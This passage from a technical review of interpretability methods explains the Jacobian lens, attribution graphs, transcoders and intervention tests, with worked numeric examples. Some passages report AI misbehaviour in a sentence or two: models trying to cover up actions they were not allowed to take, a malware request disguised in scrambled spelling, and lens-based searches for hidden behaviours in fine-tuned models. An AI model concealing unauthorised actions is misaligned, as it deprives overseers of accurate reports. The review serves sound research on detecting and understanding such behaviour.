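The researchers then tested six kinds of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens ranked the right concept higher than the other two lenses did on all six, though only modestly higher than the logit lens on two. On multi-step questions, removing its direction for the concept from the activations changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. Gurnee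 and colleagues regard this as a virtue because the lens is meant to reveal intermediate steps.

Fitting J takes more work. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), each prompt requires one forward pass and one backward pass per dimension of the state, although the backward passes can run in batches. With 300 prompts and a 4,096-dimensional state, that is about 1.2 million backward passes. Gurnee and colleagues found that as few as ten prompts were enough to outperform the other lenses. Once J is known, each cell needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

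The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so on a text about blackmail it showed "black" and "ext". *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the lens's readouts are most informative in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the depth in Sonnet 4.5. Below that range, the cells are mostly noise.

Some of that noise seems to come from the lens itself. *R-Lens* changes how derivatives pass backwards through the network, so that fewer errors accumulate on the way to early layers. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, it showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first showed it at layer 14. On most models, removing its directions from the first half of the layers also reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions, so the early readouts had a role in the answer and were not just word associations. Readouts did not improve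 on the smallest models.

The Jacobian lens has trouble with small models more generally. *J Lens*, an attempted replication on GPT-2, found it about 100 times worse than the logit lens by the median rank of the right token, even with the best settings. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text, which tend to have unusual activations, out of the fit improved the average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from leaving out early positions in Sonnet 4.5, so a fitting procedure that works for one model may not work for another.

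Fitted lenses can also be biased towards particular tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models by using lenses to decode the differences between the fine-tuned and original weights. At single layers, the Jacobian lens usually ranked words for the hidden behaviour higher than the logit lens did. Combining layers rarely helped, because the same unrelated tokens scored highly in many of them. On a heatmap, such tokens would form a long streak that looks like a stable concept.

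A refined version, the J++-lens, ranked the right words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 tests. It averages the Jacobian separately over eight groups of similar activations, then weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediate steps on a set of practice questions. It therefore depends on the choice of those questions, unlike the original Jacobian lens, which needs only ordinary text.

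The logit lens is still one of the best tools for a first look at a model, since it needs no fitting and works reasonably well in later layers. The tuned lens is better for following the model's next-token prediction, and the Jacobian lens is better for finding intermediate steps that larger models don't write out. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the Jacobian lens finds variables, not the algorithm that computes them. A column that shows "Mars" and then "red" doesn't establish that the model derived "red" from "Mars". Gurnee and colleagues test such steps by swapping the direction for one intermediate concept with the direction for another and checking whether the answer changes to match. A successful swap shows that the model used the concept, but not which heads and MLPs turned it into the answer.

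## Circuit graphs: what the nodes and edges stand for

Researchers draw circuit graphs to show how one step of a model's computation leads to the next. The nodes are parts of the model, and the edges are effects of one part on another. Graphs that look alike can mean different things. For example, a node may be a feature active on one word of one prompt, or a whole attention head scored over hundreds of prompts.

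### From MLPs to transcoder features

The attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in March 2025 are among the most detailed circuit graphs. The team made them for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model.

The nonlinear step in each MLP is the main obstacle to drawing such a graph, because it leaves no simple way to divide the output among the inputs. A sparse autoencoder doesn't help much, since it describes activations at one point in the model, not how one activation is computed from another. A transcoder learns to predict the MLP's output from its input using a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

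Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists how active that layer's features are, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output. The encoder matrix E determines what the features read, and the decoder matrices D determine what they write. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions and penalises feature activity, which keeps most features at zero.

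The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active on each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%. The largest one for the small model had 10 million features and an error of about 12%. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions produces a replacement model. For the small model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in half of the cases tested. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, but the gap is still large.

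Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the answer had 3.7 steps when each layer had its own transcoder and 2.3 with the cross-layer version. The longer graph included a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the longer one also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph leaves out that interaction.

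### Building a graph for one prompt

Once the transcoder exists, the procedure for a single prompt is as follows:

1. Run the original model and record its activations, its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales each state.
2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the MLPs, and add the difference between each real MLP output and its prediction as a fixed error term.
3. Hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
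4. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributes to every later feature and to the most likely output tokens.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output.

Steps 2 and 3 create what Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model. On this prompt, its activations and outputs match the original model's exactly. This isn't evidence that the transcoder has learned the right mechanism, because the error terms would correct its predictions however bad they were.

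The finished graph has four kinds of node: features, input tokens, error terms and outputs. A feature that is active at two token positions has a node for each. With attention and rescaling frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the contributions of earlier nodes simply add up. For a source feature s and a target t, the edge is:

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

w(s → t) = sum over layers ℓ from s up to the layer before t of d_(s,ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

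The source's activity is a_s, the vector it writes at layer ℓ is d_(s,ℓ), and the vector the target uses to read the residual stream is e_t. The matrix J_ℓ describes how the frozen model carries a vector from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target's position and layer, through every route in the residual stream and the attention heads.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 10 and can reach a target feature at the last position only through two attention heads. The first head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.6. Before that weight is applied, the vector the head passes on has a dot product of 1.5 with the target's reading vector per unit of activity. For the second head, the attention weight is 0.1 and the dot product is −1. Then w is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, and the edge is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The calculation takes the attention weights as given and does not explain them.

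An edge's weight is the amount the source contributes to the target's input, which may differ from the effect of removing the source. If a feature has incoming edges of 3, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 2.5, its input is 3, so it is active with a value of 3. Removing the source whose edge is 1 lowers the input to 2, which switches the feature off. Its activity therefore falls by 3, three times the edge's weight.

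### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate each node's influence on the output through every path. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total coming into its target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, then:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

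I is the identity matrix. The matrix A contains the paths with one edge, A² those with two, and so on. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it, and B adds up the strengths of all the paths between each pair of nodes. A node's influence is its entry in the output's row of B. If the graph has several outputs, the researchers average their rows, weighting each by its output's probability.

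Here is a tiny invented graph for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas:

| Target | Incoming edges |
|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | "Dallas" token 6, error term 2 |
| "say a capital" feature | "capital" token 4 |
| "place names" feature | "Dallas" token 1, "capital" token 1 |
| Output "Austin" | "Texas" 5, "say a capital" 3, "Dallas" token 1, "place names" −1 |

The absolute values of the edges into "Austin" add up to 10, so "Texas" supplies a share of 0.5. The "Dallas" token supplies 0.1 directly. It also supplies three quarters of the input to "Texas" and half of the input to "place names", so its total influence is 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.525.

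| Node | Influence on "Austin" | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" token | 0.525 | 28% |
| "Texas" | 0.500 | 54% |
| "capital" token | 0.350 | 72% |
| "say a capital" | 0.300 | 88% |
| Error term | 0.125 | 95% |
| "place names" | 0.100 | 100% |

If we keep nodes up to a cumulative share of 90%, the error term and "place names" disappear. A second round prunes edges. Each edge's score is its share of the target node's input multiplied by the target node's influence. By default, this round keeps the edges that account for 98% of the total score, which here is all five remaining edges.

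The pruned graph is slightly misleading because "Dallas" now looks like the only source of "Texas", although a quarter of the input came from the error term. The default threshold for nodes is 80%, which would also remove "say a capital" and leave the "capital" token with no path to the answer. A missing path in a pruned graph may therefore just reflect the threshold. Influence is also unsigned, so "place names", which pushes *against* "Austin", would have the same score if it pushed in favour.

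### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "Austin" when it had to continue the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that the state was Texas and then recalled the capital.

In Lindsey and colleagues' simplified diagram, features for Dallas contribute to a group of features related to Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" contribute to features that make the model output the name of a capital city. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group both contribute to features that promote the word "Austin", which raise its logit. Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut that skips the Texas step. The graph therefore suggests that two-step reasoning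 contributes to the answer on this prompt but is not its only source.

The same analysis of a prompt about Oakland gave a diagram with the same structure, with California in place of Texas and Sacramento in place of Austin. This suggests that the intermediate step of identifying the state is not specific to Dallas. The researchers also tested the steps in Haiku itself. For example, when they replaced the Texas features with the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

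A graph with more than one output helps to explain how adding contributions can pick out the one city that is both in Texas and a capital. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features for "say a sport" raised the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The path from Michael Jordan led to basketball features, which raised the logit of basketball and lowered that of football. The "say a sport" features narrow the answer to a sport, and the basketball features decide between sports. On a graph with basketball as its only output, both would appear just as support for the answer.

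### Supernodes

The boxes in these diagrams are supernodes, groups of features that researchers treat as a single node. Pruned graphs often contain hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. In the acronym example that ends in "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and the three features contribute to the same later nodes.

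Grouping also compensates for features that are narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature that was active on all of them. A "say during" supernode can combine the features that promote the word, but its members may change from prompt to prompt, which makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

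To calculate an edge between two supernodes, the researchers add up the shares of input that each target feature receives from the source group. They then take an average over the target features, giving more weight to those that get more of their input from outside their own group. Suppose a "Texas" supernode has two features. One gets 80% of its input from "Dallas" and 20% from "state". The other gets 40% from "Dallas" and 60% from the first Texas feature, so its weight is only 0.4. The edge from "Dallas" is then:

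(1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 + 0.4) = 0.69

A plain average would give 0.60. The weighting stops a feature that mostly echoes its own group from diluting the contribution of the source.

Someone still has to decide which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their outputs and connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Some features fit poorly in the researchers' own groups. For example, one feature in the Michael Jordan supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. The researchers also leave out nodes they consider necessary but uninteresting, such as those for "this is a math problem".

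Feature labels can be wrong even when the subject is simple. The researchers initially mistook a feature that detects the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that detects sums ending in 5. They discovered the mistake by plotting the feature's activity over all additions of two numbers below 100. A feature like "harmful request" can't be checked this way because its possible inputs can't all be listed.

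Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured intervention effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Another team might still have grouped the features differently. Moving the doubtful features in and out of a group and recalculating the edges would show how much the diagram depends on those choices. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces the manual work, which would also make it easier to apply the same rules to many graphs.

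### Graphs of heads and circuits for whole tasks

Two newer methods draw graphs without transcoders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026) introduced ACC++, which traces why attention heads attend where they do. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a software library that finds the heads and MLPs that matter for a task. The table compares both methods with attribution graphs and with global weights, an attempt to connect transcoder features in a way that holds for every prompt.

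| Graph | A node is | An edge is | It covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | A feature at one position, a token, an error term or an output | A linear contribution, with attention frozen | One prompt |
| ACC++ | An attention head, an MLP or a token embedding | A signal that causes a head to attend to a token | One prompt |
| CircuitKIT | A head or an MLP | The estimated effect of patching a connection | Many prompts for one task |
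| Global weights | A transcoder feature | A fixed weight between two features | All prompts |

#### ACC++

Before the softmax, the score that determines how much a head at position d attends to position s is:

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

The states at the two positions are x_d and x_s, and Ω combines the weights the head uses to compare them. ACC++ splits each state into the outputs of earlier components, and splits Ω into separate channels by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each pairing of a component with a channel is a possible signal. The method ranks the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one until that weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges. ACC++ starts from the components that affect the answer directly and repeats the process backwards through the model.

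The ranking has to use the attention weight because raising a score has no effect if every other score rises equally. Suppose two positions have scores of 3 and 1, which gives the first an attention weight of 0.88. Removing a signal that adds 2 to both scores leaves the weight at 0.88, but removing one that adds 2 to only the first lowers it to 0.5.

This makes the graphs much smaller than those an earlier version of the method produced. For sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a book, the average graph for Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. Across all the tasks and models tested, the number of nodes fell by 38% to 93%.

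Franco and colleagues also traced a version of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. An ACC++ graph has no "Texas" node, because its nodes are components of the model. A concept can appear only in the description of a signal, which another language model writes from texts where the signal is strong. A judge model then checks whether the description fits those texts better than random ones. On the John and Mary sentences, the descriptions passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A description only has to do better than chance to pass, so even those that pass may be vague.

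ACC++ traces backwards only from attention, so it does not explain what the MLPs do. Its strengths are almost the opposite of those of an attribution graph, which describes what the MLPs do but treats attention as given.

#### CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT offers thirteen methods of finding a circuit. Several of them approximate activation patching to avoid running the model once for every connection. The simplest scores the connection from component u to component v as:

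score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · (slope of the task measure with respect to v's input)

The outputs of u on two contrasting prompts are x_u and x′_u. This is a straight-line estimate, so it can fail on an activation plateau, where the slope is close to zero even if a full patch would change the answer. By default, Seth and colleagues recommend averaging the slope at several points between the two prompts, which makes the estimate less likely to miss a jump.

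In the library's graph view, a node's colour shows the type of component, its size shows its score, and an edge's opacity shows the edge's score. A slider hides edges below a chosen score. These choices are sensible, since colour suits categories better than amounts. A faint edge has a low estimated effect, but the drawing doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is.

The comparison view places circuits from different random seeds, methods or tasks side by side, with heatmaps showing how much they agree. Each seed draws a different sample of prompts. The library measures agreement by the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 50 nodes with 45 in common score 45/55, or 0.82. With the default method, the average over three seeds was between 0.80 and 0.92 for six models on two tasks.

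That is good agreement, but the index depends on how much of the model each circuit contains. Two random selections of 30% of the nodes would score about 0.18, and two of 70% would score about 0.54. A comparison should therefore show the value expected by chance.

Agreement between seeds also does not guarantee agreement between methods. On the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 Small, the default method found nine of the fifteen heads that earlier research had identified. Another method, CD-T, found none of them, although its circuit scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two tests of whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour. Twelve of CD-T's fifteen highest-scoring components were MLPs, which could not count as matches because the earlier list contained only heads. Evidently, a large circuit can preserve a behaviour under more than one ranking of its components.

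A task-level graph may also combine mechanisms that no single prompt uses together. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuits for the same task depended on the order of the names, while Pythia's depended on smaller changes in wording. Across languages, the models often reused the same heads but passed different signals between them. A graph of heads averaged over languages would show the shared heads but not the differences in those signals.

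#### Weights that hold for every prompt

Transcoders make another kind of general graph possible. Part of every edge in an attribution graph comes from a fixed number, the dot product of what one feature writes and what another reads, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. Virtual weights don't depend on the prompt, so they could in principle form a single diagram of the whole replacement model.

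Unfortunately, millions of features share the same residual stream, so many pairs have large virtual weights although they are never active together. Such weights have no effect on ordinary text. To filter them out, the researchers multiply the weight V between source i and target j by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

adjusted weight = V × (average of a_i a_j) / (average of a_j)

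For a feature that promotes the names of games, the adjustment removed many unrelated connections. But it also removes some important ones. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the adjusted weight between them is zero. The adjustment also ignores connections that run through attention.

Restricting the graph to a narrow subject worked better. Ameisen and colleagues used only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems and found that most of the connections made sense. Features for particular numbers fed features for combinations such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which fed features for sums ending in 5. An attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows this pattern for one sum, and the virtual weights show that it extends to others.

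### What the graph leaves out

#### Attention patterns

Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. Sometimes the reason it attended there is the whole explanation. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally" because a head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the head attended to it.

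The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model had chosen 1945.

In a November 2025 update, Anthropic researchers studied attention directly in a case of this kind. Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful purpose, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Harm-detecting features active at the answer options interacted with a refusal feature at the position where the model chooses, and together they reduced attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. An attribution graph would have treated the reduced attention as given.

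One way to fill this gap is to include the features that determine each attention score. Every score depends on pairs of features, one at each of the two positions being compared, so the number of possible explanations grows with the square of the number of active features. Several heads may also share a task, so examining them one at a time can mislead. Ameisen and colleagues suggested training substitutes for attention layers, much as transcoders substitute for MLPs, and the research group OpenMOSS has worked on graphs with interpretable attention.

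*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, training it further so that most attention connections have no effect. In ten graphs from a GPT-2 model, the retrained version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attention-based contributions. In one example, five heads accounted for 80%, compared with more than forty in the original. These graphs are far easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may not do the task in the same way as the original.

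#### Error terms

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In the invented graph above, error nodes account for 12.5% of the influence that reaches the output from the graph's starting points. The other 87.5% comes from the input tokens, a share that Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the small model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

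Error terms make up more of the graph when the text is unusual. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graph showed that features related to refusal were active, but not what had activated them.

#### Inactive features

A feature can also matter because it is *not* active. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these "can't answer" features are suppressed, but a graph of active features has no node for them. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. That works if someone already suspects what to compare, but otherwise they would have to search tens of millions of inactive features.

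#### Pruned nodes

Ameisen and colleagues measured the effect of pruning with a completeness score, the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from tokens and features still on the graph. For one acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default of 80% left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a threshold of 70% left 27 nodes and 0.58. The diagrams in papers usually show even less, because the researchers then pick out the parts they find most interesting. Anyone who publishes such a diagram should give its scores and link to the unsimplified graph, as Anthropic does for its case studies.

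The published examples are also atypical. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes.

### A change of priorities at Anthropic

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Attribution graphs were part of that effort. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also looking for ways to describe what models do at other levels of detail.

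One reason for the move away from ambitious reverse-engineering is that researchers increasingly have to investigate actual cases of unwanted behaviour, such as models trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Another is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

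These reasons concern what safety research needs most urgently, so the change is not in itself evidence that attribution graphs are inaccurate. A partial graph could still help explain a single incident if the mechanism it shows exists in the original model and not just in the replacement.

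## Testing a circuit graph by changing its nodes

An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because its edges describe a substitute called the local replacement model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the substitute's error terms belong to one input, so it behaves identically to the original only on that input. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate further away. Changing a feature in the original model shows whether the two models still agree when the activations differ from those the input produced.

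### How a substitute can match the output and still be wrong

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah trained a transcoder to copy this network. Most of the training examples were random lists, but 5% were the same list, three 1s followed by zeros. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this list and outputs the whole answer at once. Nothing in the original network corresponds to that feature. Training favoured it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

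Both networks give the same output on the repeated list, but a small change to the input shows that they compute it differently. If we lower the first number from 1 to 0.9, only the first output of the original network falls. In the transcoder, the second and third outputs fall too, because the feature responds less strongly to the list as a whole. The false feature disappeared when Olah penalised differences between the two networks' slopes during training, though he describes the work as very preliminary.

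Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model that computes a logical formula in a known series of steps. The transcoder could match the model's behaviour while replacing a chain of steps with several one-step connections. In the Dallas example, a similar error would produce a graph where "Dallas" promotes "Austin" directly, even if the model had first identified Texas. Changing the graph's nodes might not expose the mistake, because the graph has no node for the missing step.

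### Running the test

To test part of a graph, researchers intervene on the original model:

1. Choose a feature or supernode and record its activity on the prompt.
2. Multiply that activity by a number M. A value of 1 leaves it alone, 0 removes it and −1 reverses its contribution.
3. Choose the range of layers in which to apply the change, since a cross-layer feature writes to many layers.
4. Run the model on the same prompt, and record the later features and the logits.
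5. Compare the changes with those the graph predicts.

If the feature's activity is a and it writes the vector d_ℓ at layer ℓ, the intervention sets the MLP output at each layer in the range to:

new y_ℓ = original y_ℓ + (M − 1) a d_ℓ

Ameisen and colleagues call this constrained patching. The original y_ℓ comes from the unmodified run, so the change cannot affect the MLPs inside the range, only those after it. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range one layer at a time, so they can affect each other. It captures more of the feature's total effect, but each recalculation adds error, and it tests any one edge less precisely. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for making and testing these graphs, offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default.

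Subtracting the feature's vector at every layer during an ordinary run can remove the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 2 units at layer 2 and 3 units at layer 3, and the model's own layer 3 produces those 3 units only in response to the 2. Removing the 2 also removes the 3, so subtracting another 3 would leave −3 instead of 0.

The last layer of the range affects the result. In the acronym example that ends in "DAG", the "Analytics" features act mainly through other features at layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues expected suppression to have its full effect if the range ended before layer 13, and a smaller effect if it extended further, because a longer range stops the intermediate features from responding. For each group in this example, they used the range that lowered the answer's logit most. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it makes the effect look larger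 than it would with a range chosen in advance.

Constrained patching also guarantees part of the test's result in advance. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention fixed during the intervention, as in the graph. If the patching range ends at the target feature's layer, the target must then change by the amount on the direct edge, because the graph and the experiment do the same linear calculation. Suppose feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes the answer. Suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, so the informative result is whether C and the answer also fall.

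### What the experiments found

The case studies mostly supported the graphs. In the Michael Jordan example, suppressing either the features for his name or the features for "sport" greatly changed the logit for "basketball" but affected the other group less, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

For 36 + 59, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the features for "6 + 9" and for sums ending in 5, but left the size path mostly intact. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. The graph was more useful for predicting which path would fail than for predicting the model's answer.

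Hanna and colleagues tested the Dallas circuit in Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the activity of the Texas features by −4, set the California features to 10 times their original activity, and applied both changes in layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. In another test, the model switched to English while continuing a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan when they set the Spanish-language features to −2 times their normal value.

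These experiments show that the features can control the answer in the expected direction. To test how well graphs predict effects in general, Ameisen and colleagues took the graphs for 20 prompts, removed each feature in turn, and measured how much every later feature changed. The size of the change had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or the feature's activity did. *DifFRACT* (2026) ran a related test on an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], and reports comparable accuracy.

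A Spearman correlation compares only rankings, and influence has no sign. The correlation of 0.72 therefore means that features with more influence on a target usually had larger effects on it, but not that the graph correctly predicted the size or direction of those effects. Direct edges may also explain some of the agreement, for the reason given above.

A stricter test makes the same change in the substitute model and the original model, then compares all the later effects. One layer later, the two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even a prediction of the ideal length would have an error of 0.36 (1 − 0.8²), so most of the error at this layer was probably in the direction of the change rather than its size. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues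 suspect that the fixed rescaling factors are partly responsible.

Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, although they reconstruct ordinary activations more accurately. Lower reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't show that a transcoder is closer to the model's own mechanism. The graphs look fairly reliable for coarse predictions a few layers ahead, but much less reliable for predicting the exact effect of one feature on a distant one.

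### Reading an edge as a slope

A graph also predicts the slope of a dose-response curve at the unmodified state. An edge's value is the source feature's activity a multiplied by a weight w, the rate at which the target's input changes with that activity. The predicted slope is therefore w if the horizontal axis shows the activity itself, and aw if it shows the multiple M.

A feature may affect the output through several paths. Each path contributes *a* times the product of its weights, and the total slope is the sum of these signed contributions. The influence score used for pruning cannot replace this sum, because it discards signs and rescales the inputs to each node.

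Take an invented feature whose paths contribute a total of 3.0 to the logit difference between the right answer and its main rival. The predicted change in the logit difference is:

predicted change = 3.0 × (M − 1)

The table compares this prediction with two other curves, also invented.

| Multiple M | Graph's prediction | A later feature switches off | A backup switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
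| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| −1 | −6.0 | −1.5 | −3.3 |

The third column shows saturation. The feature acts only through one later feature, to which it contributes 4 while another source contributes −2. The later feature therefore has an activity of 2, and each unit of that activity adds 0.75 to the logit difference. The later feature's activity reaches zero at M = 0.5, so suppressing the first feature further has no effect. In the last column, a backup component begins to respond at M = 0.5 and offsets 60% of any further loss. The graph has no node for this component because it was inactive on the original prompt.

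All three curves have the same slope at M = 1, so the graph is right about the unmodified state in each case. A researcher who tested only M = −1 would see a quarter of the predicted effect in the saturated case and just over half in the case with a backup, and might wrongly reject the graph. A better test would include small changes such as M = 0.9 and M = 1.1, for which the graph predicts −0.3 and +0.3. If the measured slope differs from the graph's prediction even for these small changes, the size of the dose does not explain the mismatch. Recording the later features as well as the output would help distinguish saturation from compensation.

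The example also shows why removing a feature often leaves the answer unchanged. If the logit difference starts at 4.0, removing the feature lowers it to 1.0, so the right answer still has the higher logit. Even if the graph's prediction is exactly right, the answer changes only when M falls below −1/3.

### Groups and large doses

Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative multiples to change an answer. When they added a feature that was absent from the prompt, they often had to make it much more active than usual. They suspect their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. For example, similar features outside the chosen group could still carry much of the same information. In the acronym example, the "say _A" group contained only one feature, and reversing it hardly changed the answer, but setting M to −5 had a visible effect.

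Such doses make the evidence harder to interpret. A transcoder feature is never negative in an ordinary run, so even M = −1 puts the model in a state the feature could not produce by itself. The Gemma experiment went much further, with multiples of −4 and 10. Its result is good evidence that the features can redirect the answer, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute at normal strength.

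Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, used constrained patching to compare ways of choosing features. They edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B to change a fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looked for features whose role in the graph changed. They then altered those features in the unedited model. Altering a single feature rarely had much effect, but altering groups of them did. Across 24 edits, altering the top 5% of the selected features raised the logit of the new answer by 9.98 relative to the average logit, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features with the highest influence in the graph.

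The two methods were almost equal at suppressing the old answer, with falls of 42.4 and 41.3, so the graph's influence scores were already a good guide to what to suppress. But Friedman and Song reported each set at its own best dose and range of layers, and the falls are far larger than necessary to change an answer. A fall of 42 relative to another token's logit divides the odds between the two tokens by more than 10¹⁸. A comparison at small doses would be better evidence of the features' normal roles.

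### Markers and levers

A feature or neuron can reliably predict a behaviour even if changing that feature or neuron doesn't change the behaviour. Research on hallucination, in which a model gives a plausible but false answer, provides an example. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, trained a classifier to predict hallucinations from the activity of fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons. In one Mistral model, it was right 78.4% of the time on general-knowledge questions, compared with 61.7% for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

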